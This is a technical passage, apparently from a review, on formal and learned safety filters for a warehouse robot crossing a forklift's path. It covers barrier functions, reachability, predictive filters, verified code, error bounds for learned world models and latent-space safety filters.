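where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all, so the robot can never cross into the unsafe region.

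Suppose the robot in the aisle is driving straight at a rack, at distance $d$ and speed $v$, and can brake at $b = 1$ m/s². A suitable function is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The distance shrinks at the rate $v$, and the speed changes at the rate $a$, the acceleration that the planner proposes. This gives $\dot h = -v(1 + a/b)$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, the condition becomes

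$$a \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 1$ per second and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot may still accelerate at up to 0.25 m/s² when it is 3 m from the rack. At 2.63 m it can at most hold its speed, and at 2 m it has to brake at 0.42 m/s² at least. At 1.125 m, its full stopping distance, it has to brake as hard as it can. With $k = 4$ it could hold its speed until 1.5 m from the rack but would then have to brake much more abruptly.

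The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the planner's proposal. Here, that means capping the acceleration. If the action also includes steering, the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in each cycle.

Finding $h$ is the difficult part. The distance $d$ alone would not work, because braking directly changes only the speed, so the inequality would contain no action to restrict. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough safe region the key challenge of the method. Programs can search for $h$ automatically if the equations of motion are polynomials, but this takes a moderate to large amount of computation. The standard form of the method also requires the control input to enter the equations linearly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied it to lane keeping and to adaptive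 cruise control, where the car in front may change speed but only with limited force.

For a forklift, $h$ must also subtract the distance the forklift could cover while the robot brakes, which is 3.3 m at the forklift's top speed of 2.2 m/s. The robot would have to start slowing down 8.1 m from the forklift with $k = 1$, or 4.8 m with $k = 10$. The 4.8 m is slightly less than the passive safety distance of 4.98 m because the inequality assumes that the robot corrects its action continuously, whereas a robot that decides ten times a second needs some extra room.

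### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

If nobody can guess a good $h$, a computer can calculate the best possible one by treating the encounter as a game. The robot tries to avoid a collision, and the forklift tries to cause one. Let $\ell(x)$ be a score that is negative in a collision and positive otherwise, such as the gap between the vehicles. The value function is

$$W(x) = \max_{\text{robot}}\;\min_{\text{forklift}}\;\min_{t}\;\ell(x(t)),$$

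the smallest score during the whole encounter if the robot plays as well as it can and the forklift responds in the worst way. Where $W$ is positive, the robot can avoid the collision whatever the driver does. The filter leaves the planner alone there, and when $W$ gets close to zero, it switches to the robot's best move, which comes out of the same calculation.

In a straight aisle, the game is easy to solve by hand. If the specification is passive safety and the robot can't reverse, its best move is to brake, and the most dangerous thing the forklift can do is drive straight at it. At 1.5 m/s, $W$ is the current distance minus 4.43 m, which matches the passive safety distance calculated without the reaction time. A numerical solution is more useful where both vehicles can steer and the best move isn't obvious.

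Hamilton-Jacobi reachability requires equations of motion for both the robot and the forklift, and limits on everything the forklift can do. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five variables. One robot and one forklift on open floor already need five: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each speed. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has ten billion points. A second forklift adds four variables and multiplies the number of points by a hundred million. Chen and Tomlin avoid this growth, without losing accuracy, for systems that split into independent parts.

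Other systems need approximations. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on DeepReach, which uses a neural network to approximate $W$. This makes larger problems feasible, but an approximate value function cannot be used to prove safety until someone bounds its error. The method also assumes that the surroundings are known in advance, as *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. A pallet left in the aisle changes $\ell$, so the calculation would have to start again.

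### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a recovery in every cycle. It looks for a sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that minimizes

$$\lVert u_0 - u_{\text{planner}} \rVert^2,$$

subject to two conditions: every predicted state must be safe, and the last one must be a state in which the robot can stay safe for good. If the planner's action can begin such a sequence, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that works, which may be a slight turn or a little less speed.

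A predictive safety filter is model predictive control with a different goal. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) used this connection to also guarantee that the vehicle settles on its intended path, and demonstrated the result on a driver-assistance task. The filter needs a model that is accurate over the whole prediction horizon. For the robot in the aisle, that horizon is at least the 1.5 seconds it takes to stop, or 15 steps of 0.1 seconds.

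The filter's computation per cycle grows much more slowly with the number of variables than in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. But if the equations are nonlinear, the solver may not find a solution in time even though one exists. The filter can then follow the rest of the last sequence it found, much as black-box Simplex does. With a forklift nearby, every sequence must also be safe for every way the forklift could move.

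### From the proof to the machine code

These proofs all concern equations and exact numbers, but the robot runs machine code that rounds. A programming error could also make the filter accept an action that the proof forbids. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, a chain of tools that extends the proof to the executable program.

Their model is a robot that drives towards an obstacle and can set its speed instantly. It may keep driving only if the distance is at least $\varepsilon v_{\max}$, the farthest it could travel before the next decision. The proof then passes through four stages:

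1. The proof checker KeYmaera X confirms that this rule prevents collisions in the model.
2. The tool ModelPlex derives two checks from the model and its proof, one for the planner's commands and one for the motion that the sensors then observe.
3. A translation replaces each exact number with a pair of 32-bit integers that are certain to enclose it. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown, and the robot brakes if the check of a command comes out unknown.
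4. A compiler with its own machine-checked proof turns the program into code for ordinary ARM or x64 processors.

Bohrer and colleagues also list the remaining assumptions. The sensor readings must be exact, the software that drives the motors must be correct, and the planner must be unable to overwrite the filter's memory. Some of the proof tools, including the arithmetic solver, must be free of errors. If the observed motion contradicts the model, the guarantee no longer holds. The robot can still brake, but there is no proof that braking will help.

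The program was tested on a small robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s. A deliberately faulty planner sped up close to an obstacle. The fallback controller took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. The robot's laser sensor could be off by 3 cm, so a margin of about that size was added. The sensor also detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and no margin compensates for an obstacle that the sensor misses.

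A loaded warehouse robot cannot stop instantly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to robots that accelerate, brake and follow curves. It proved that the robot stays close to its path, keeps to the speed limit at each waypoint, and can always reach the next waypoint.

They then ran the program with a simulated car on three courses. The planner's commands failed the check less than 5% of the time. The car's motion departed from the model far more often. On the slowest course, which was the closest to warehouse driving, this happened 4% of the time with the best steering controller. On the fastest, at about 30 m/s, it happened 66% of the time. The car never broke the safety rules, but the proof does not apply when the car departs from the model, so only the tests support its safety during those stretches.

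The second proof also doesn't cover the forklift. Bohrer and colleagues chose to verify path following because proofs of collision avoidance need restrictive assumptions about the obstacles. The safety of a path past a forklift therefore depends on the waypoints the planner chooses. In principle, the proof could be extended to cover the forklift by putting a rule such as the passive safety distance through the same chain of tools.

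### What the learned model still affects

The proof for black-box Simplex holds whatever the planner proposes. If a random number generator replaced the learned world model, the robot would still avoid collisions, but it would hardly get anywhere. A good model makes the robot faster. At the crossing, if the planner correctly predicts that the forklift will keep its speed, the robot can slow down early and pass behind it without stopping. If the planner wrongly predicts that the forklift will slow down, the robot has to brake hard at the last moment.

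This separation can fail in practice. If the filter gets the forklift's position from the same camera network that feeds the planner, an error in that network can cause a collision, even though the planner is formally untrusted. The same can happen if engineers use learned predictions to relax the filter's assumptions. If the model predicts that forklifts never exceed 1 m/s in a certain aisle, using that limit would shorten the passive safety distance from 4.98 to 3.0 m, but the guarantee would then depend on the prediction being correct.

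Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a filter does not remove the need for confidence in the planner. A bad planner would constantly trigger the fallback controller, and every intervention depends on the brakes and sensors working and the model being accurate.

### The price: caution and frozen robots

The filters with the strongest guarantees can keep a robot from doing its job. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a case similar to the robot in the aisle. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side, and all three filters they compared used a retreat to this pocket as the fallback.

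Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot can still retreat after one more step. With this filter, the robot used its planner's actions 55% of the time and never reached the goal. With a filter based on control barrier functions, it used them only 29% of the time. Under both filters, the robot kept going back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. The third filter, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time that the planner can stay in control before the fallback has to take over. It let the robot hide once and then drive to the goal, using the planner's actions 88% of the time.

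Kim and colleagues trace the difference to what the filters check. The two unsuccessful filters check whether the robot could retreat now or one step later, even if driving on would be safe. The filter at the crossing would have had the same problem if it had only checked whether the robot could stop, because it would have made the robot brake even for a driver who had slowed down.

Looking further ahead helps only if the filter can predict how the obstacle will move. In the simulation, the obstacle moved at a steady 3 m/s, and gatekeeper looked up to ten seconds ahead. In ten seconds, a forklift whose driver may do anything could travel up to 22 m in any direction. In real traffic, gatekeeper would probably lose much of its advantage unless the site restricted where forklifts can go.

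A robot can also get stuck without any traffic. If its goal lies directly behind a rack, the planner keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps cancelling it, so the robot comes to rest in front of the rack. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyzes such resting points in general. They don't violate the safety specification, so a safety proof won't reveal them.

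The fallback can also do damage. The robot at the crossing brakes at 2 m/s², which is enough to topple a tall, narrow box. The designers of the F-16 system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Warehouse staff might well do the same if a robot keeps stopping for no visible reason.

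Finally, the filter depends on its hand-written model and on perception. Mitsch and colleagues account for bounded sensor errors as they do for weak brakes, by requiring a longer distance. If the forklift's measured position can be wrong by 30 cm, for example, the robot has to stay at least 30 cm farther away. But if the camera misses the forklift altogether, the filter calculates as if the aisle were empty and lets the robot drive on.

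## How accurate are learned world models, and can their errors be bounded by proof?

The safety filters described so far don't rely on the learned world model, but they make the robot cautious. A filter that used the model's predictions of forklift speed could let the robot drive closer to forklifts, but engineers would first have to know how far off those predictions can be.

### Predictions compared with real recordings

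*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of learned world models for robot arms and human hands by comparing their predictions with real recordings. A model gets the first camera image of a recording and the full list of movements that followed, then generates the rest of the video without seeing another real image. The 335 recordings show people and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Those with human operators last about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them fail. The recordings include failures because otherwise a model that always predicts success would look accurate. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, while the generated video shows a successful grasp.

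The seven models were IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0, JointControlVideo, OSCAR and the Nano version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. One of the scores, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the positions of things in the video match their real positions. On one of the robots, the AgiBot G2, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm over the first thirty seconds but 45.4 for the object it was handling. All seven models scored lower for the object than for the arm.

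The overall score averages position, appearance and physical outcome. Cosmos 3 scored 53.99 over the first thirty seconds and 26.60 over whole recordings. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell less, from 73.86 to 63.33. This may be because it receives the arm's intended pose as a map aligned with the image, or because it was earlier trained on a similar AgiBot robot. Accurate positions did not ensure the right outcome. One prediction scored 80.8 for position but showed a drawer still open when the real robot had closed it.

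These scores are not distances, and none of the tasks involves driving, so nobody can convert them into an error in metres for the forklift. The shortest stretch that Duan and colleagues scored was ten seconds, about five times as long as the crossing takes. Still, the gap between arm and object probably also exists between robot and forklift, because the arm's motion follows almost directly from the commands that the model receives, while the motion of the fruit or the forklift does not.

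A model that mistakes failures for successes is especially dangerous to plan with. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a released model to score 484 action sequences that had failed when a simulated robot carried them out. The model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5, which counts as a predicted success. Sequences that had succeeded scored only 0.002 higher on average, so the model hardly distinguished the two.

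Xu and colleagues then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and trained the model further on the results. In four training runs, the share of failures rated as successes fell to between 30% and 43%. In the run with the lowest share, the model also rejected 38% of real successes instead of 31%. On a different set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but rejected 99% of real successes, so a low rate of false optimism can mean that a model predicts failure almost every time.

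This kind of repair requires examples of failures. A robot arm can produce them by repeatedly dropping cups, but warehouses won't deliberately crash robots into forklifts for training data, so they would have to simulate the crashes. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes training with simulated failures for robot arms, using 25,600 simulated segments, nearly half of them from failed attempts.

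### How errors grow, and how planners find them

A model that is accurate one step ahead can still be far off after eight, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose it underestimates the forklift's speed by 0.1 m/s. In every quarter-second step it places the forklift another 2.5 cm too far back, or 20 cm over the two-second crossing. These errors only add up, but errors can grow much faster if the predicted behaviour depends on the predicted position. Suppose the model has learned that drivers slow down for a robot if they are more than 4 m away and otherwise keep going. An error of 20 cm can then switch the predicted speed between 2 m/s and 3 m/s, after which the error grows by a metre every second.

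Planning makes this worse because, as with a learned safety classifier, the planner tends to pick plans that the model wrongly favours. Suppose it compares 300 plans that would all just touch the forklift, and the model's estimate of the gap is right on average but typically off by 20 cm. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan will seem to leave a gap of almost 60 cm, and the robot will touch the forklift when it carries out that plan. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) call this model exploitation. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), any optimizer can do this, whatever its search method, if it concentrates on errors that are rare in the training data.

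A world model with low test error can still mislead a planner. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that models are trained to match recorded outcomes, while a planner must correctly rank possible outcomes, most of which never happened.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect directly. They ran the cross-entropy method on a published latent model, DINO-WM, in a task that requires going through a door between two rooms. After every round of the search, they carried out the current best plan in the simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which the search minimizes, kept falling throughout. By round 30, the search's plans failed on 52% of the problems that it had solved at some point. With LeWorldModel, the corresponding figures were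 16% on a task with a cube and 47% on a reaching task.

Tian and colleagues found no reliable sign of a bad plan in the predictions, because the predicted end of a bad plan looks as realistic as that of a good one. Keeping actions within the range of the training data helped only partly. A small extra network worked better. It infers the total movement commanded between two consecutive predicted states, and plans whose actions don't match are penalized. On the door task, this raised success from 39% to 76% and increased planning time by at most 3.1%. The check is not backed by a proof, and about a quarter of the plans still failed, partly because recorded positions in the training data disagreed with the images. A model trained further on corrected positions reached 82%.

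Planners do not always exploit model errors, though. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the search lost at most 8% of the solved problems. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares predicted with actual returns (total reward, with later rewards counting less). All planners overestimated the return by about 2 when looking ten steps ahead. The planners that combined gradients with sampling, which might be expected to exploit errors more, did no worse than those that only sampled.

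### A bound on the growth of errors

The usual bound on compounding error needs two numbers. One is $\epsilon$, the largest error the model can make in a single step. The other is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states. If $\delta_T$ is the error after $T$ steps, the next step stretches it by at most $L$ and adds at most $\epsilon$:

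$$\delta_{T+1} \le L\,\delta_T + \epsilon.$$

Starting from zero error and adding up the terms gives

$$\delta_T \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $\epsilon T$ if $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this also for systems that involve chance. They showed that $L$ can be the constant of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller, and that the bound cannot be improved for deterministic linear models.

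With a one-step error of 1 cm and quarter-second steps, the bound grows as follows:

| $L$ | 5 steps (1.25 s) | 8 steps (2 s) | 16 steps (4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 cm | 4.2 cm | 4.9 cm |
| 1 | 5 cm | 8 cm | 16 cm |
| 1.2 | 7.4 cm | 16.5 cm | 87 cm |
| 1.5 | 13 cm | 49 cm | 13 m |
| 2 | 31 cm | 2.55 m | 655 m |

If the driver slows to 2 m/s, the forklift is still 2 m from the robot's path after eight steps. With $L = 1.5$, the bound is tight enough to show that the forklift has not arrived by then, but with $L = 2$ it is too loose, even though the model may be perfectly accurate. At $L = 1.5$, reducing the one-step error tenfold, from 1 cm to 1 mm, only extends the time that the bound stays below 2 m from 11 steps to 17.

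The bound protects against model exploitation. If $\epsilon$ covers every state and action, it also covers the plan that the planner picks, even if prediction errors led to that choice. But ordinary tests cannot establish such an $\epsilon$, because they measure only the average error, or the largest error so far, in recorded situations. A statistical method such as conformal prediction can use held-out data to compute a bound that fails with at most a chosen probability, but the theorem needs a stronger guarantee.

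Chance events weaken the result further. If nobody can know whether the driver will slow down, a model can at best get the probabilities right. Asadi and colleagues measure the distance between the predicted and real probability distributions, which is the average distance outcomes would have to be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. This average can be small even when rare errors are large. For example, an error of 2 m in one crossing out of a hundred, with no error in the others, averages 2 cm.

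The constant $L$ can also be very large for a neural network. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) examined a small network whose most sensitive direction stretches differences by a factor of 49 in one step. With $L = 49$, an error of 1 cm at each step could grow to 24.5 m after three steps. The simple bound ignores that half of the network's 96 directions don't stretch differences at all, and that an error rarely points in the worst direction at every step.

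### A horizon read from the model itself

Wang uses more detailed information, the model's Jacobian. This table lists how much each number in the next latent state changes when one number in the current latent state changes slightly, so a latent state of 192 numbers gives a 192-by-192 table. Multiplying the Jacobians along a predicted path shows how a small initial error would grow. If the error grows on average by a factor $e^{\lambda}$ per step, with $\lambda$ above zero, the prediction stays useful for a number of steps proportional to $1/\lambda$.

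To turn this into a proof, Wang looks for a way of measuring distance in the latent space under which no step, anywhere in the region considered, stretches a small difference by more than a factor $\Lambda$. An initial error $\epsilon$ then stays below a tolerance $E$ for at least

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(E/\epsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\kappa}{\ln \Lambda} \right\rfloor$$

steps, where $\kappa$ corrects for how much the new measure distorts ordinary distance. If the tolerance is 100 times the initial error, $\kappa = 4$ and $\Lambda = 1.3$, the certified horizon is 14 steps. The theorem holds for errors small enough that the Jacobian describes their growth. It needs no data from the real system.

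That last property is also the theorem's main weakness. The theorem limits how fast two predictions from the same model can drift apart, but it does not show whether either is correct. A model that wrongly predicts that every forklift stops dead would have an unlimited certified horizon, because a 10 cm error in a forklift's starting position would stay at 10 cm.

The method gave close bounds for networks trained on a simple, evenly chaotic system. On more complicated systems, including a chaotic one with 40 variables, it could not certify any useful horizon. For large published networks, Wang therefore estimates $\lambda$ along the model's own predictions, without proof. With a tolerance of 0.2, the estimated horizon is $\ln(1/0.2)/\lambda$, which is about six steps for $\lambda = 0.27$. Wang then compares this estimate with the number of steps the prediction actually takes to drift from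 the simulator by more than the tolerance.

The largest comparison used TD-MPC2, a published family of latent world models for controlling simulated bodies such as walkers and hoppers. It covered 84 sets of trained weights for 28 tasks. For 42 of these sets, small errors did not clearly grow and the method gave no horizon. The predictions mostly stayed close to the simulator for 13 of the 42 but still drifted away from it for the other 29.

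For only 11 of the remaining 42, the estimated horizon was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one. Most of the other estimates were too long. In the median case, predictions lasted half as long as estimated where errors grew quickly ($\lambda \ge 0.25$) and a third as long where errors grew slowly. If a robot at the crossing had an estimated horizon of eight steps and its prediction lasted half that long, the prediction would expire after one second, which is less than the 1.25 seconds the robot needs to stop.

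The larger test showed that the estimate can be unreliable even where errors grow quickly, contrary to what an earlier test on 15 of the models had suggested. According to Wang, this is because the Jacobian shows how fast errors grow but not how large they are at the start. In 25 of the 42 cases, the error typically passed the tolerance within three steps, before growth had much effect. In the 15 cases where predictions lasted at least five steps, the median ratio of measured to estimated horizon was 0.94. This is encouraging, but Wang sorted the cases this way only after seeing the results.

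Among TD-MPC2 versions with 1 to 317 million parameters, larger models did not give more reliable estimates. For V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta model with a billion-parameter encoder, the horizon estimated from the Jacobian was nine steps, but on 40 recordings of a real robot, the error exceeded the tolerance from the first step. Wang concludes that the estimate is usable only together with a measured check, so it cannot replace testing.

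Wang's most complete guarantee is for models with a built-in symmetry. If the real system has the same symmetry, the prediction error is exactly the same in every symmetric version of a situation. A robot tested with a forklift approaching from the left would then have the same error with one approaching from the right. That error can still be large, and the guarantee doesn't hold if drivers behave differently on the two sides, for example because they keep to the right of the aisle.

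### Finite models that a verifier can check

A more indirect approach replaces the learned model with one small enough to check completely. This is usually a finite Markov decision process, which lists the states, the available actions, and the probabilities of each next state. Once the robot's rule for choosing actions is fixed, a program called a model checker can calculate the probability of ever reaching a collision.

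For the crossing, one could divide the forklift's 6 m into twelve cells, the robot's 4.2 m into nine, and the forklift's speed into three ranges. That makes 324 states, which is easy to check. But a forklift 2.1 m away and one 2.4 m away may share a cell, even though only the second leaves the robot time to cross.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, train a network to find a good division by itself and prove a bound on what the division loses. Let $\phi(s)$ be the finite state that stands for the real state $s$. The behavioural distance $\tilde d(s, \phi(s))$ is the largest difference between the two in the value of any property from a broad family, such as the probability of a collision. Averaged over the states that the robot visits in the long run,

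$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d(s,\phi(s))\big] \le \frac{L_R + \gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

$L_R$ is the finite model's average error in predicting rewards, and $L_P$ is its average error in predicting the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and an event $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one.

Suppose only collisions matter, so the reward term drops out, and $L_P$ is 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.099. If the model checker computes a discounted collision probability of 1%, the real one could be as high as about 11% on average. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 shrinks the bound to 0.009, but it also gives later collisions less weight, so a collision at the eighth step counts only 43% as much as an immediate one.

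The inequality is a theorem, and engineers can estimate both error terms from samples with a chosen level of confidence. This makes it more useful than a bound that requires the worst error in every possible state. But it limits only an average, and collisions happen in rare states. A second theorem limits the behavioural distance between two real states that share a finite state. Its bound is the right-hand side of the inequality above, multiplied by the sum of the reciprocals of the two real states' frequencies. If the robot spends a thousandth of its time in each of them, the bound becomes 2,000 times as large, which with the numbers above is too large to constrain a probability.

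The robot also has to run a simplified controller that chooses actions based on the finite states, because the guarantee doesn't cover the original controller. The surroundings have to settle into stable long-run frequencies, which a warehouse with changing shifts and seasons might not do. Finally, $\phi$ must never confuse a collision with a safe state, which Delgrange and colleagues assume but do not prove.

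### Learning and verifying together

A bound estimated under last month's traffic may be wrong today. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to deal with this by making verification part of learning. While the robot gathers experience, it would update its world model, recalculate how far it can trust that model, and have a verifier approve or reject changes to its behaviour. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and there is no complete system yet. The parts are at different stages:

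| Part of the proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that follow from a logical specification | logics in which a robot can provably learn from a limited amount of data | wider use in training |
| Verification during learning | proofs that a change does no harm under any model consistent with the data, mostly for small problems | a practical method that also plans with a large world model |
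| Error bounds that adapt to new behaviour | bounds for fixed data, such as the one above | reliable updates while the robot's behaviour changes |
| New world models written as programs by a language model | model checkers that can examine such programs | a working loop of writing, checking and correcting |

One of Delgrange's examples is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, it discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data include no forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. This would be a sensible response to the missing forklift data, but it works only if the error estimate detects this gap.

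If a corridor were blocked, the language model would write a new description of the warehouse, and the verifier would check the robot's plan against it. A model checker can show that the plan is safe if the description is accurate, but confirming that the description matches the building again requires data from the warehouse floor.

### From latent states to metres

All these bounds have the same problem when the model works on latent states. The safety specification for the crossing concerns the distance in metres between a robot and a forklift, while $\epsilon$, $\delta_T$ and the tolerance are distances between lists of numbers, which have no fixed meaning. If engineers multiplied every latent number by ten and adjusted the predictor to match, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the prediction error would be ten times as large. Wang encountered this problem with V-JEPA 2-AC,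 where the latent states of consecutive real observations already differ by about 0.68, more than three times the tolerance.

A small latent error can be a sign that the encoder has discarded information. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, $\epsilon$ and the bound would both be zero. Training prevents that, but the encoder can still drop a single important fact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the robot needs to know to choose a safe action. For example, they could differ in whether someone is sitting in a parked forklift.

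A proof about metres therefore has to include the encoder. Suppose a decoder $D$ reads the distance to the forklift from the latent state. Let $e$ be its largest error on the latent state of any real image, and let $M$ be the largest change in its output, in metres, per unit of latent distance. The error of a distance predicted $T$ steps ahead is then at most

$$e + M\,\epsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}.$$

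With $M = 0.5$ m, a one-step latent error of 0.02, $L = 1.5$ and eight steps, the second term is 0.49 m. If $e$ is 0.3 m, the total is 0.79 m, which the robot could add to its safety distance.

A verifier can in principle calculate $M$ from the decoder's weights, but not $e$, because that would require a mathematical description of every image that could show a forklift 3 m away, in any light, from any angle and behind any amount of plastic wrap. Engineers can instead measure $e$ on test images or bound it statistically.

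Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, try to give latent states a physical meaning from the start. They note that nearly identical images can show quite different physical states, so a model that predicts images well may still get positions wrong. In their method, some latent variables stand for quantities such as position and speed. An equation of motion with a known form predicts these variables, and training estimates its unknown constants, such as mass or friction.

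Exact positions are hard to obtain for training, so Mao and colleagues pair each training image with a set of noisy estimates. Training moves the latent number towards their average. The true value only has to lie within a known interval around that average. For a distance that ranges from 0 to 20 m, a 5% interval is 1 m wide, so the average may be off by up to 0.5 m. A warehouse could get such estimates from radio tags or laser scanners on the forklifts.

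In tests of balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a small racing car, the method made more accurate long-range predictions than models that learned everything from data, and it recovered the true physical constants. The most reliable version first compressed the image with an ordinary encoder and then used a separate network to extract the physical quantities.

A latent number that stands for the forklift's distance is much more useful to a verifier than an arbitrary list of numbers. It can go straight into the passive safety formula, and the known equation of motion limits how fast errors can grow. But the method assumes that the camera images contain enough information to recover the position, which is false while the forklift is behind a rack. Training also lowers only the average error on the images it uses. It gives no upper limit on $e$ for the next image, so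 the proof still depends on a measured limit.

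## Do safety filters built inside a learned world model work?

The safety filters described so far need formulas in physical quantities such as distance and speed, so they cannot cover hazards like a toppling stack of loosely wrapped cartons. A latent safety filter needs no formula because it does the whole check on latent states, and every part of it is learned from data. On a handful of tasks, such filters have prevented many but not all spills, toppled blocks and collapsed towers. None of the tested filters came with a sound proof of safety.

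### From labelled images to an override

Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It has five steps:

1. Engineers train a world model on recordings of the robot, some of which end in failure.
2. A person marks the images in which something has gone wrong.
3. A classifier learns the failure score $\ell(z)$ from these labels. It is negative if the latent state $z$ counts as a failure.
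4. A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model. It learns a value function $V$, which estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure, and a safety policy, which picks the action most likely to avoid it.
5. During operation, the world model predicts the latent state that the planner's action would lead to. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

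The classifier alone would react too late. In one simulated recording of a robot arm knocking over two blocks, the classifier flagged a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the value function flagged it at step 14, when they began to tip.

The value function is a learned version of the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Ideally it satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

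where $a$ is an action and $\hat z'$ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the model's predictions, if the model allows for chance. The maximum selects the robot's best action, and the minimum makes $V$ negative if the robot has already failed or if every action leads to failure.

The latent state in the simulated tests had 544 numbers, so calculating $V$ on a grid was out of the question. The program instead trains a network to satisfy a slightly different equation:

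$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1 and gives the present score a little extra weight. Repeating this update with exact arithmetic would always lead to the same $V$. A network trained on a limited number of imagined situations only approximates this $V$.

This filter lacks two protections that the hand-written ones had. Its fallback is another network instead of a simple, trusted controller. It also averages over what the world model predicts a forklift driver will do, instead of preparing for the worst the driver could do.

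Suppose the robot at the crossing has to decide now whether to brake or cross, and the model gives a 90% chance that the driver will slow down. If crossing scores 1 when the driver slows down and −1 when he doesn't, the average score is 0.8. A filter with the threshold of 0.3 used in the tests on a real arm would let the robot cross, and the forklift would hit it one time in ten. Engineers could replace the average with the worst of several predictions, as Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest, but this would help only if the predictions include a driver who keeps going.

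### A car, three blocks and a bag of candy

The first test was a simulated driving problem with a known answer. The car drove at a constant 1 m/s, could go straight or turn left or right, and had to avoid a round obstacle. The filter received camera images and the car's heading. It classified states as safe or unsafe almost as accurately as a network that was given the car's true position, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) of 0.984 against 0.987. From 250 starting states in which an exact controller could always avoid a collision, the filter's policy avoided it in 240 and the policy given the true position avoided it in 246.

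Manipulation tasks are closer to the hazards that can't be written as a formula. In a simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, and a trial counted as a failure only if one fell over. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other trials. Another filter, which estimated the probability of failure, reduced failures to 22% at its stricter setting but left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

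In one test, a real Franka arm, a common research robot, had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, and a single candy outside the bag counted as a failure. The planner had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it tended to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A planner trained on good demonstrations spilled candy in 1 of 15 trials with the filter and 1 of 15 without it, so the filter did not interfere with that planner.

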